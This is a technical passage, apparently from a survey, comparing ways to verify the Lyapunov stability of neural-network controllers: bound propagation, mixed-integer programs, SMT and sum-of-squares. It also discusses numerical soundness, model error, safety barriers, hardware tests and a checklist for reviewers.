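The verifier can also split on a neuron, as a mixed-integer solver does. Each branch then has an extra constraint on the state, which step 4 would ignore. Suppose the linear bound on a branch is −x, for x between −1 and 1, and the branch fixes a neuron with input x as on. Step 4 gives a maximum of 1, at x = −1, but the branch contains only states with x ≥ 0. The verifier may therefore add βx to the linear bound for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 lowers the maximum to zero. These multipliers are the β in the name, and the verifier tunes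 them along with the slopes.

For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN usually splits on neurons. Controllers have few inputs, so Yang and colleagues split the state box instead. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the same. In its largest proof, for a quadrotor problem with eight states, the verifier visited 2.7 billion subproblems in about 0.8 hours, or nearly a million per second. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' cart-pole check needed roughly 400 mixed-integer programs.

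*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the number of cells by using smooth networks with a known limit H on their curvature. Within a distance r of a cell's centre, such a network differs from its tangent plane by at most ½Hr². Halving the cell's width therefore cuts this error bound to a quarter, while a bound that uses only the largest slope is cut to a half. If the slope and curvature are both at most 1, an error of at most 0.0001 requires r = 0.0001 with the slope alone and r = 0.014 with the tangent plane. The tangent plane therefore allows cells 141 times as wide, though each takes somewhat longer to bound.

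### When the verifier is complete

The bounds are always sound. Whether the search can settle every claim depends on the functions and on what the verifier splits.

If everything is piecewise linear, splitting on neurons makes the method complete, as it does for a mixed-integer solver. Once a branch fixes every mode, the best multipliers give the exact maximum on that branch.

Bounds on sines, products and quadratic Lyapunov functions stay loose even when every neuron's mode is fixed, and only smaller cells tighten them. As with Wu and colleagues' cells, splitting the state box enough times will prove any condition that holds with some margin everywhere, and evaluating one state per cell will eventually find a violation of any condition that fails. The equilibrium is an exception because the margin vanishes there. The cut at x = 0 avoided this problem in the example, but nonlinear dynamics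 generally require a tolerance or an excluded region around the equilibrium.

### Checking only the certified region

Yang and colleagues' condition applies only where V is below ρ, so a bound-propagation verifier can pass a cell in two ways. The bounds must show either that V is at least ρ throughout the cell, or that the decrease condition and the limits on the next state hold throughout it. Many cells far from the equilibrium pass on the first test alone.

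To find the largest workable ρ, the procedure starts from an estimate made during training. It multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor until verification fails, or divides it until verification succeeds, and then bisects. Each value of ρ it tries requires a full verification run.

Training doesn't involve the verifier at all. A gradient search on a GPU finds large batches of counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN runs only afterwards. Three other features of the training help the final proof:

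- The box starts small and grows.
- A penalty on the size of the weights keeps the networks from becoming steep, which tightens the bounds.
- Another term lowers V at chosen states that the certified region should include. These states come from a level set of the LQR controller's Lyapunov function, so that the region grows evenly in all directions.

The restriction to V < ρ was essential for the planar quadrotor. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease over the whole box, the gradient search kept finding counterexamples during training, so there was no point in attempting a proof. With the restricted condition, they trained a controller that α,β-CROWN verified in 1.1 hours.

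#### Controllers that do not see the whole state

A real controller often has only sensor readings. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network, an observer, that corrects an estimate x̂ of the state at each step by comparing the actual readings with those expected from x̂. If the estimate is ever exactly right, it stays right. The closed loop now has to track the estimation error as well as the true state, which doubles the number of state variables, and V, now a function of both, has to fall.

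They verified two such systems, to their knowledge the first with neural network controllers. One is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle and can apply at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts. The other is a quadrotor that holds its height using six lidar rays, which measure distances up to 5 metres. The proof took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor.

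#### The comparison with a mixed-integer solver

Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier on networks that Wu and colleagues' method had trained:

| System | States | Mixed-integer solver | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path-following car | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum is start-up time. The advantage grows with the number of states, up to a factor of nine, though some of it may come from the less demanding condition rather than the faster bounds.

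The drone's row compares only speed because the original proof was incomplete. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude a small box in which every state variable is below 0.1 in magnitude. Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state with at least one variable below 0.1. In a box that extends to 1 in each of six variables, this leaves 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the volume, so the solver never checked nearly half. After the error was corrected, training on the drone no longer succeeded. Wu and colleagues' drone results, reported earlier, therefore don't count as a certificate, and the largest system their method has verified is the cart-pole, which has four states.

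The networks in these studies aren't much larger than those in mixed-integer proofs. Yang and colleagues' pendulum controller has four layers of 8 neurons, and its Lyapunov network has layers of 16, 16 and 8. That makes 112 neurons if the Lyapunov network is counted twice, compared with 46 for Dai and colleagues' pendulum. The quadrotor's controller has only 16 neurons, and its Lyapunov function is quadratic. α,β-CROWN mainly added the ability to handle the quadrotor's sines and cosines directly, without replacing them with a fitted network.

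### Training on the bounds themselves

A network can satisfy the condition everywhere and still be hard to verify because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Training on counterexamples does little to tighten them, since it only lowers the violation at individual states. Shi and colleagues instead train the network to lower the verifier's upper bounds on the violation over whole cells. Gradient descent can do this because linear bound propagation consists of differentiable operations.

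Over the full box the bounds are too loose to be useful, so the training set consists of cells:

1. Divide the box into a grid of cells.
2. Adjust V and the controller to lower the upper bounds that are still positive. A smaller term in the loss lowers the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each cell.
3. Halve every cell whose bound is still positive, in the direction that gives the lowest total loss.
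4. Repeat, then pass the final cells to α,β-CROWN as its starting point.

A further term rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by raising V above ρ almost everywhere.

For the planar quadrotor, the training set grew from 46,336 cells to 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6% of the cells passed without another split, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest. The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. It measures each region by its volume in the state space, which is an area when the system has two states.

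| System | States | Yang: proof | Region | Shi: proof | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Path-following car, looser input limit | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 6.3 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not available | not available | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
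| Planar drone | 6 | not available | not available | 16 s | 47 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 49 s | 54 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

By the same measure, a pendulum model from Wu and colleagues' method has a region of size 53. With Shi and colleagues' method, the certified region covers 88% of the pendulum's box.

Volume ratios exaggerate the gain when there are many states. The lidar quadrotor's region has 164 times its previous volume, but with eight states, it is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The region still fills only about 0.1% of its box.

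The proof times also exclude training. Shi and colleagues trained for 1.5 hours on the planar quadrotor, compared with 8 minutes for Yang and colleagues' method, so their total is slightly longer, 1.51 hours against 1.24. On the lidar quadrotor, the longer training leads to a shorter total, 2.8 hours against 9. That result depends on reusing the training cells, because α,β-CROWN didn't finish within 12 hours when it started from the undivided box.

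According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's Lyapunov benchmark and trained its networks with the same method.

### Continuous time and regions beyond the training box

In continuous time, the state changes at a rate f(x), and the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, which means that V must decrease in the direction the state is moving. This condition multiplies the gradient of one network by a function that contains another, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to such conditions in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, with new linear bounds for the derivatives of smooth units such as tanh and the sigmoid.

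Their training aims for a special Lyapunov function W, due to Zubov, that also marks the edge of the region of attraction. W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 in the rest of the region and approaches 1 at its edge. One formula for it is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|^p dt),

where the integral follows the trajectory from x forever. If the trajectory doesn't converge, the integral is infinite and W is 1. For the one-dimensional system with rate −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, setting a = 1 and p = 2 gives W = x²/(2 − x²). This reaches 1 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1.

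Li and colleagues use a running estimate of W to choose training states. They draw one batch from inside the estimated region and another from where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region, which fills less than 1% of the box for the cart-pole. They also simulate trajectories from inside the region and enlarge the box to contain those that converge. A second stage then uses gradient search to remove the remaining counterexamples.

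Both stages were necessary on the cart-pole. With the first stage alone, every run passed a test on simulated trajectories, but none passed verification. With the second stage alone, or with random sampling in the first stage, no run passed the simulation test.

The verified condition requires V to decrease on the band of states where V lies between c₁ and c₂, and requires the state to move inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the side of the box. Every trajectory from V ≤ c₂ then enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. This guarantee is stronger than the one from excluding a ball, since a trajectory may enter the ball and then leave it. The verifier adjusts c₁ and c₂ during the search. If it finds a counterexample near either end of the band, it narrows the band to exclude it. The cells it has already verified remain valid, so it avoids the repeated runs of a bisection.

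| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path-following car, looser input limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 21 hours |

On these two-state systems, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times as fast as the SMT solver dReal. Its running time still rose from seconds with two states to most of a day with four. Verifying Shi and colleagues' discrete-time cart-pole took 2.7 seconds, but the region was far smaller, with a size of 1.35 compared with an average of 306.

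Li and colleagues tested their largest claims empirically but did not prove them. For the planar quadrotor, they report a region about 150,000 times as large as the previous best, or seven times as wide in each of six directions. A gradient search found no counterexample in it, but α,β-CROWN did not verify it. In 58 hours, the verifier proved that trajectories never leave the smaller set V ≤ 0.2, but this doesn't show that they converge. For the 3D quadrotor with twelve states, over a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer gradient searches often still found counterexamples.

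Li and colleagues also reran the training of the earlier methods with five random seeds. Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in four of five runs on the pendulum with the strong motor, two of five with the weak motor and one of five on the cart-pole. The single results in the previous table are therefore better than a user should expect from one attempt.

### SMT solvers

An SMT solver such as dReal checks whether the negated condition has a solution, meaning a state in the region that violates the condition. dReal uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of the region that contain no such state, and splits what is left. It returns either a proof that no state violates the condition or a small box in which the condition fails or comes within a set tolerance of failing. The proofs are sound, but a reported failure may be a false alarm. dReal accepts tanh, sines and products without encoding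 them, which made it the usual choice for smooth networks in continuous time.

Chang, Roohi and Gao used the SMT solver dReal in 2019 for neural Lyapunov control, one of the baselines in Wu and colleagues' experiments. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* also uses SMT solvers to find counterexamples and proofs. Yang and colleagues write that Chang, Roohi and Gao's approach struggled on systems with more than two states. Li and colleagues object, more basically, that its controller is not guaranteed to output the input that holds the machine at its goal. If it doesn't, the goal is not an equilibrium, and no Lyapunov argument can show convergence to it. Dai and colleagues construct their controllers to output the required input at the goal.

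The method remains practical for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a learned controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three states. The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but small deviations die out there because the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop all have real parts of −7.48 or less. The plots also show the Lyapunov function V decreasing at points well outside the certified set, so the region of attraction is probably larger than the proof covers.

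### Sum-of-squares certificates

All the methods so far check a given V. Sum-of-squares programming searches for V and proves its properties in the same optimisation problem. It relies on the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, it is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with p = σ₀ + σ₁g. For example, 1 − x is nonnegative wherever 1 − x² is, because

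1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²).

Finding such polynomials is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, so there are no binary variables and no branching.

Detailleur and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks, because three polynomial conditions exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output y: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The candidate V can be a polynomial in the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so it can bend where the network does. The dynamics must also be polynomial, which excludes a pendulum unless a polynomial replaces the sine in its equations.

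Showing that V decreases on a limited region is not enough to prove stability. They illustrate this with x⁺ = 2x on the interval from −½ to ½. The system is unstable, but V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 satisfies the decrease condition there because V peaks at the equilibrium and falls as the state moves away. The usual procedure therefore also searches for a sublevel set of V that contains the equilibrium and lies inside the region. None exists in this example, because any sublevel set containing the equilibrium also contains x = 2 and x = −2, where V is zero, and these points are outside the interval.

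Smooth units are harder to describe. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, point out that tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomial conditions can only enclose it. For an input of 1, tanh outputs 0.76, but a simple enclosure allows any output between 0 and 1, and V must fall for all of them. They propose units that behave like tanh and softplus but have exact polynomial descriptions, though an engineer has to choose these units before training. They also replace the two-stage procedure with programs that enlarge the certified region directly.

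A failed search proves little, since some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and a higher degree might succeed. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of variables, and the decrease condition involves the state, the neurons and the input at two successive steps. With two states, one input and four neurons, there are 14 variables, and a general polynomial of degree four needs a matrix with 120 rows. With the 32 neurons of Yang and colleagues' pendulum controller, there are 70 variables and 2,556 rows. Most terms are absent, which solvers can exploit, but for large networks the user usually still has to restrict the form of V.

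### Choosing a method

| | Mixed-integer program | Bound propagation | SMT solver (dReal) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | undecided neurons | number of states | number of states, size of the formula | neurons and polynomial degree |
| Units | ReLU, leaky ReLU | also tanh and sigmoid | also tanh and sigmoid | ReLU exactly, tanh by enclosure |
| Dynamics | piecewise affine, fitted network or enclosed | general nonlinear | general nonlinear | polynomial |
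| Result of a failed check | worst state in the box | some counterexample, or unsettled cells | a box where the condition fails or nearly fails | no counterexample |
| Needs a candidate V | yes | yes | yes | no |

For a discrete-time system with known nonlinear equations and up to about eight states, bound propagation with splits of the state box is the best first choice. Of the methods compared here, it gives the fastest proofs and the largest verified regions, and it needs no fitted model.

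The mixed-integer program can have an advantage on systems with more states, because the number of binary variables depends on the number of neurons, not on a grid over the states. Dai and colleagues verified a 3D quadrotor with twelve states, more than any system that Yang, Shi or Li and their colleagues verified, although the quadrotor proof covers only a small box and uses a fitted model. The mixed-integer program is also exact for systems that are themselves piecewise affine.

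The choice of verifier also depends on the purpose of the check. For a proof, the sign of the bound is enough. Training on the largest violation, as in Dai and colleagues' worst-case method, requires the true maximum and the state that attains it, and a gradient search can't guarantee either. Ledesma Martin and Pauli combine the two approaches by using α,β-CROWN to compute the linear bounds on the dynamics in their mixed-integer programs.

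For continuous-time systems with two or three states, dReal is simple to set up, and α,β-CROWN is worth the extra work if dReal takes too long. Sum-of-squares programming suits systems with polynomial dynamics and a small ReLU controller when there is no candidate V.

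## What a passed check guarantees about the real system

A passed check proves that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a region for one model of the machine and one network, both evaluated in exact arithmetic. To apply the result to hardware, an engineer has to assume that the model predicts the next state accurately, that the solver made no numerical errors, and that the onboard computer runs the same network.

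### A margin for model error

When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations of motion, V decreased along the pendulum's trajectories but sometimes increased for the 3D quadrotor, whose fitted model is less accurate. A large enough margin in the decrease condition prevents these increases.

If the predicted next state is never off by more than δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error can raise V by at most Lδ per step. V therefore falls on the real machine wherever the decrease m(x) proved for the model is greater than Lδ. For the fixed margin ζ that Wu and colleagues require outside their excluded ball, this means ζ > Lδ. For the margin εV(x), adding up the errors over t steps gives

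V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − ε)^t V(x(0)) + Lδ/ε.

The proof now guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the trajectory must also stay in the verified region. If Lδ ≤ ερ, V cannot rise above ρ, the level of the certified set. Any ring of possible next states around the box must also be wider by δ.

The one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with inputs between −0.15 and 0.15, passed the check for |x| ≤ 0.7. Here V = |x|, so L = 1. V falls by 0.8|x| for |x| up to 0.15 and by 0.15 − 0.2|x| beyond that, so it falls by only 0.01 at the edge, |x| = 0.7. If the true growth factor is 1.21, the model's error is at most 0.007 and the result still holds. If it is 1.22, less than 2% above the modeled value, the error at the edge is 0.014 and the result fails, because the state moves from 0.7 to 0.704 and then diverges.

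With a constant push of 0.02, V is guaranteed to fall only for |x| between 0.025 and 0.65, and the state comes to rest at 0.025 instead of zero. The state can still converge to the equilibrium x* if the error shrinks as the state approaches it. This is guaranteed when the error is at most κ|x − x*|, the proved decrease is at least c|x − x*|, and c > Lκ. This kind of bound can suit Dai and colleagues' fitted models, which by construction have no error at the equilibrium.

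Finding δ is the hard part. Regression gives an average error, but the margin depends on the maximum error. An error of 0.1 at one sample in 10,000, with no error elsewhere, gives a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶. If the equations of motion are known, bound propagation can give an upper bound on the difference between them and the fitted network. For a physical machine, measurements can show that a proposed δ is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough.

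The constant L makes the margin cautious, since V is rarely at its steepest in exactly the direction of the error. Putting the error into the mixed-integer program avoids L:

x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, with −δᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ δᵢ for each state variable.

Including the error w adds one continuous variable per state and no binary variables of its own, and the solver finds the worst w for each state. Because the error can now push the state off the equilibrium, the search has to exclude a neighbourhood around the equilibrium.

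Verifying the equations of motion directly removes the fitting error, but the equations are still a model. In Wu and colleagues' pendulum test, the model advances the angle by the current velocity times the 0.05-second step length. The velocity can change by up to 10.6 radians per second during that step, so a real pendulum could end up about 0.26 radians, or 15°, away from the predicted angle.

### Numerical errors in the solver

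Mixed-integer solvers can also make mistakes. According to Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, virtually all of them use floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances, so they cannot rule out that accumulated rounding has affected the result. Dai and colleagues accept an explicit tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, and its effect on V can be calculated, but rounding inside the solver is harder to account for. If it makes a subproblem's upper bound slightly too low, the solver may discard that subproblem even though it contains a counterexample.

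Large big-M constants increase this risk. In double precision, neighbouring numbers near 10⁹ are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding a constant of that size can erase a smaller violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites 2021 work in which Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical weaknesses of a MILP solver to attack a verifier.

The simplest precaution is to require a decrease well above the solver's tolerances everywhere outside the excluded ball. This makes a false pass unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the tolerances don't bound the total rounding error.

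Exact arithmetic rules out errors caused by solver tolerances. Since version 10.0, released in November 2025, the open-source solver SCIP can solve MILPs with rational data without tolerances. The weights of a stored network are floating-point numbers and therefore rational, so the whole program can be stated exactly. The solver can then prove that the maximum is exactly zero at the equilibrium, and the check doesn't have to accept 10⁻⁶ as zero. The exact mode doesn't support quadratic objectives, so it can't be used with quadratic Lyapunov functions.

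#### Proofs that another program can check

SCIP can also write a certificate of its branch-and-bound search for an independent program to check. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), only the checker then has to be trustworthy, and it is much simpler than the verifier. A counterexample needs no certificate, because anyone can evaluate the network at that state.

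For a linear program with no solution, the certificate is a list of weights. Multiplying the constraints by these weights and adding them gives an impossible inequality. In the one-dimensional example, if V does not fall at some positive state in the branch where the second neuron is off, then 1.2x − 0.15 ≥ x, so 0.2x ≥ 0.15. Multiplying the limit x ≤ 0.7 by 0.2 gives 0.2x ≤ 0.14. Together, these require 0.15 ≤ 0.14, so the branch contains no such state. A complete proof is a tree of case splits with a contradiction like this at the end of every branch.

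*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for ReLU networks that writes its proofs in a standard format. A separate checker using arbitrary-precision arithmetic accepted over 99% of the proofs. In the one case where the verifier gave a wrong answer, the proof showed which steps might have caused it. The proofs do not cover preprocessing, the stage that turns the network and the property into constraints, so checking them would not reveal a mistake there.

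Proof size is the main practical obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs as extremely large and presents a method for removing unused steps. The best version of the method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

### The network on the onboard computer

A correct proof about the network's real-number formula may not hold for the deployed program. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel hardware can change the order of operations from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or on this order, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the deployed network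 computed a different function from the one in the proof.

Those networks were built as attacks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for ordinary image classifiers. A certifier that assumed real arithmetic issued false certificates, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3 found no false certificates.

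Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Single-precision numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences between neurons. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. A controller altered in this way could pass a mixed-integer check and still command its motors in coarse steps.

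The model-error margin δ can include the controller's rounding error. If the deployed command differs from the verified one by at most η, and each unit of change in the command changes the next state by at most K, then rounding adds Kη to δ. This is usually negligible in single precision with ordinary weights, but it may not be if the controller stores its commands in 8 bits, because a torque range from −6 to 6 newton-metres then has steps of 0.047 newton-metres.

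Murray's similar remedy for classifiers adds a bound on the rounding error, valid for every input in the neighbourhood, to the margin the certifier already requires. The Rocq theorem prover has checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The method works for ReLU networks but not for networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, whose floating-point versions introduce rounding of their own.

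One can also verify the controller's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of them and wrong verdicts for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, bounding the difference between the code and the formula is more practical.

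### Disturbances, sensor noise and delay

The decrease condition assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the controller. A persistent disturbance such as wind acts like a model error, so its largest effect per step also adds to δ. A single gust only moves the state once. If the new state is still in the certified set when the gust is over, the proof applies again from there.

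Sensor noise reaches the machine through the controller. If the measured state is off by e and the controller's output changes by at most G per unit of state, the command is off by up to Ge and the next state by up to KGe, so a steep controller amplifies noise. In the one-dimensional example, G and K are both 1, so a measurement error of 0.02 has the same effect as a push of 0.02. If a filter or observer estimates the state, its error also changes over time, and a full proof has to include that error in the state, as Yang and colleagues do.

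Delay can't be covered by a small margin. Near the equilibrium, the example's controller applies −x, which reduces the state to a fifth of its value at each step. If the command arrives one step late, the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − x(t−1).

If the state is 0.1 at two successive steps, its next values are 0.02, −0.076, −0.111, −0.057, 0.042 and 0.108. It never stops oscillating, even though the original proof is correct. Halving the controller's response to −0.5x would stabilize the delayed system.

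An engineer can verify a system with a one-step delay by adding the previous command to the state. The machine then receives the stored command while the network computes the next one, and V, now a function of both the original state and the stored command, has to decrease. Each step of delay adds one state variable per control input.

### Stability and safety

A stable controller can still steer the system into an obstacle on the way to its goal. The earlier two-state system moves (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂), and V = |x₁| + 8|x₂| falls at every step. From (0, 1), V drops from 8 to 6 while x₁ jumps from 0 to 2. If there is a wall at x₁ = 1.5, the system hits it even though it meets every stability condition.

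A barrier function B separates the states the system may visit from those it must avoid. It is negative at every unsafe state, and it must satisfy

B(x⁺) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0.

A trajectory that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state at any time step. For the example, one suitable choice is

B(x) = min(x₁, x₂, 1.5 − x₁, 1.5 − 0.5x₁ − 2x₂).

The first two terms limit the set to nonnegative states, the third keeps the present state on the correct side of the wall, and the last does the same for the next state. This B allows a start at (0, 0.75), from which x₁ rises to exactly 1.5 and then falls.

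A sublevel set of V can also serve as a barrier if it contains no unsafe states. But when x₁ = 0, V ≤ 1.5 limits x₂ to at most 0.1875, a quarter of what B allows. Dai and colleagues say their framework extends readily to barrier functions. If B is piecewise linear, the solver minimises B(x⁺) over all states with B(x) ≥ 0, and the check passes if the minimum is not negative.

A barrier function doesn't prove stability, since a robot that never moves may stay safe forever without reaching its goal. A robot that has to reach a goal without collisions needs proofs of both safety and stability.

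In discrete time, both proofs apply only at the moments when the controller acts. For most machines, the motion in between also dies out as the sampled states converge, so this limitation matters mainly for safety. A pendulum that turns at 12 radians per second covers 34° in 0.05 seconds and could hit a narrow obstacle between two sampled states that are both safe. The unsafe set in the program should therefore extend beyond the real obstacle by the greatest distance the machine can travel in one step.

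### Tests on hardware

Hardware tests of verified network controllers are still small in scale. In 2022, for example, Schwan and colleagues tested a controller verified with mixed-integer programming on a DC-DC converter. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, August 2025) reports tests on a two-wheeled balancing robot about 14 centimetres tall. The network imitated a tube MPC that was too slow for the robot's computer, and the stability proof used sum-of-squares programming.

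The robot performed two tasks of 40 seconds each, holding its position and following a moving target. Each controller made five runs per task:

| Root mean square error | LQR | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Position, holding still | 2.8 cm | 1.7 cm |
| Position, following a target | 4.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pitch rate, holding still | 0.56 rad/s | 1.03 rad/s |
| Pitch rate, following a target | 0.40 rad/s | 0.82 rad/s |

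The network kept the robot closer to its target position but rocked it more. Every run began inside the certified region, but the certificate covers a linear model that leaves out the play in the real gears and the filter that estimates the state from the accelerometer, gyroscope and wheel sensors. The tests show that the controller works under these conditions, but ten runs cannot establish a bound on the model error.

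Engineers can test the proof's assumptions more directly by recording the states during hardware runs and computing V at each step. If V rises at a step where the proved decrease exceeds Lδ, then δ was too small or the proof omitted something important. The gap between each measured next state and the model's prediction also gives a lower limit for δ.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. For "learning assurance", applicants have to provide evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. They have to define the system's operating conditions and verify the model's stability and robustness across them. "Stability" here means that small changes in the input cause only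 small changes in the output, whereas a Lyapunov proof shows that the machine settles at its goal.

EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence and does not require them. In April 2023, it published a study with Collins Aerospace on where formal methods could fit into learning assurance. The study used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. An applicant could offer a Lyapunov proof as evidence that the closed loop meets a requirement, but would still have to show that the verified region covers the intended operating conditions.

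### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should read the verification code as well as the solver's result. In Wu and colleagues' drone proof, the code left out nearly half the box, an error that a more accurate solver would not have caught.

| Item | What the evidence should include | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model and error bound | The equations or fitted network, the time step and a maximum error δ | Only a mean squared error |
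| Region | The certified set, and a proof that trajectories stay in it | Only the verified box |
| Excluded ball | Its size in physical units, its definition in the code, and what happens inside it | Only its share of the volume |
| Margin | The smallest proved decrease, compared with Lδ after adding disturbances and noise to δ | A decrease close to the solver's tolerance |
| Solver settings | Tolerances, neuron bounds, and whether each run ended in a proof | Time-outs reported as passes |
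| Independent re-check | Exact arithmetic, a checked proof or a second verifier, plus a test of the encoding at random states | A single run of one solver |
| Tests on the real system | Runs with the deployed code, sensors and delay, starting near the edge of the certified set, with V recorded | Only simulations of the model used in the proof |
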